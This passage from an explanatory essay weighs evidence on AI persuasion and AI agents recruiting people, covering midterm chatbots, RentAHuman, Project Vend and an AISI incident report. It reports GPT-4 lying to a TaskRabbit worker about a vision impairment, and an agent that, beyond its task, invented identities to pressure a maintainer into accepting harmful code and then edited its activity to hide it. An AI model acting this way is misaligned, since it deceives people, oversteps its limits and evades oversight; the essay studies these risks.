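This is weak evidence, because polls can miss for many reasons, such as misjudging who will turn out. Ads that ran for weeks would also have influenced people's answers to pollsters, so the polls would already reflect their effect. And nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the ads. At Chen and colleagues' cost of $100 per persuaded voter, $187 million would win over about 1.9 million people. A four-point error could easily hide an effect of that size in an electorate of 100 million. Much of the money also presumably replaced spending on ordinary ads, so the results could look the same if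 AI ads worked as well as those.

Ads also don't involve conversation, which is where experiments found AI most persuasive. The midterms included very few conversations between people and campaign chatbots. If each of the 35,000 text conversations that Santalucia's firm reported had the effect Chen and colleagues measured after five weeks, they would have won about 1,750 supporters across all the firm's campaigns. Parsi's 400 conversations would have won 20. Effects this small would be undetectable in an election result, so the midterms are better evidence that few people talked to campaign chatbots than that the chatbots failed to persuade them.

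#### People who already have a chatbot open

Simon's bottleneck applies to a persuader who has to approach people, but many voters now go to chatbots themselves. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes tests of seven popular chatbots and AI search tools with real questions from voters. In October, 13.9% of their answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. One gave Michigan registration deadlines that were too late. A voter who trusted that answer could have lost the chance to vote, without anyone having intended it.

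Campaigns are trying to influence chatbots' answers about candidates. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a candidate for a transit board in the Denver area who found that chatbots seemed to have no information about his race. He got profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an election reference site, so that the site would list the race. This was harmless and probably useful to voters. But the same method would also work for someone with worse motives, and a voter who asks a chatbot about a candidate can't easily tell which parts of the answer come from material a campaign planted.

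A persuader needs someone's attention on the right subject at the right time. Kalla and colleagues' eight-week trial showed that simply having a person's attention isn't enough either.

#### Operations that nobody found

Tadepalli asks whether readers have ever seen a bot account on social media change anyone's mind. He mentions hundreds of fake accounts that argued against export controls, and doubts that they persuaded anyone. He may be right about those, but people can only judge the accounts they recognise as fake. Reddit moderators missed the Zurich researchers' accounts for months. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist quoted by CNA, points out that people targeted by an operation have a reason not to publicise it.

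The lack of visible success is reasonable evidence against mass covert persuasion in 2026, but very little evidence about influence on a few chosen people. An operation that persuades millions needs many accounts or many readers, and companies, journalists and researchers are all looking for those. They may find no trace of an operation that persuades a single official or gets a dozen people to campaign against a swimming pool.

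### AI agents that hire people

An employer has less trouble getting attention, because people who want work look for offers. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, describes an early example of an AI using this. Outside researchers were testing whether the model could carry out tasks in the world, with a person operating the browser for it. The model needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, so it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether he was dealing with a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

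The worker didn't know that an AI was involved, and his part was over in one short exchange. He suspected it and asked, but he couldn't check the answer and had little reason to turn down a small job over a suspicion.

RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents hire people, openly advertises that the client may be an AI. Early tasks included collecting a package and, for $5, photographing things an AI would find "fascinating or confusing", according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*. One agent offered $100 to anyone who would stand in a busy place with a sign saying that an AI had paid them to hold it. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports that a man hired through the site held a similar sign in Budapest.

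The IRA used a persona to arrange nearly the same job in 2016, getting an American to stand outside the White House with a sign wishing "Dear Boss" a happy 55th birthday. The indictment links the date to Yevgeny Prigozhin, the Russian businessman who funded the IRA. The man in Budapest knew more than the American, because his sign identified his client as an AI. But a worker who knows that the client is an AI still may not know who runs it or what the job is for.

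RentAHuman has many more people signed up than work for them to do. Financial Express' *Beyond the bot* found more than 160,000 people signed up in its early days and 81 AI agents posting jobs, or about 2,000 people for each agent. By December, RentAHuman claimed more than 787,000 profiles, but that figure doesn't show how many jobs were completed, and Pérez Colomé's article calls the platform's success "symbolic for now". Most of the advertised jobs are errands that end the same day. An AI agent could hide its involvement by using an ordinary job site under a company's name, and its workers would then have no more reason for suspicion than the student in the leaflet case.

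#### A shop with an AI manager

People have worked for an AI for more than a day when they knew it was an AI. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic describes how its model Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set prices, answered customers, and asked employees of Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems, to restock the shelves. The employees had helped set up the experiment, so they knew the requests came from an AI.

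Claude lost money and became confused. It referred to a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee and told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blazer. The staff could laugh at this because they knew an AI was managing the shop. Workers who thought their manager was human would have become suspicious, so an AI would have to be more reliable than this to stay hidden for a month. Models have improved a great deal since then.

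#### An agent that put pressure on a stranger

In August 2026, AISI reported that an AI agent had tried to deceive real people without being told to. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge, with access to the open internet and some of their safety filters switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took action that the task didn't call for against real people or organisations. Most of these actions came from one agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5.

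In the most serious case, this agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new name. All of this took place between 25 and 28 July.

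The agent persisted after a setback by revising its approach, as a long plan requires. It failed at the decisive step, where it needed approval from someone whose job was to inspect the code. Inventing more supporters could make the request look popular, but the code would still be unsafe. AISI warns that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance.

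AISI's account doesn't say whether the maintainer realised that an AI was behind the false identities. The code was suspect whoever had sent it, so the maintainer didn't need to know this to distrust it. The maintainer never did what the agent wanted, so the case shows that an AI will try to use people this way, but not that it can keep them working for it.

The conditions were unusual because AISI had removed safeguards that the public versions have, and because in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people rather than characters in a test. AISI found no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.
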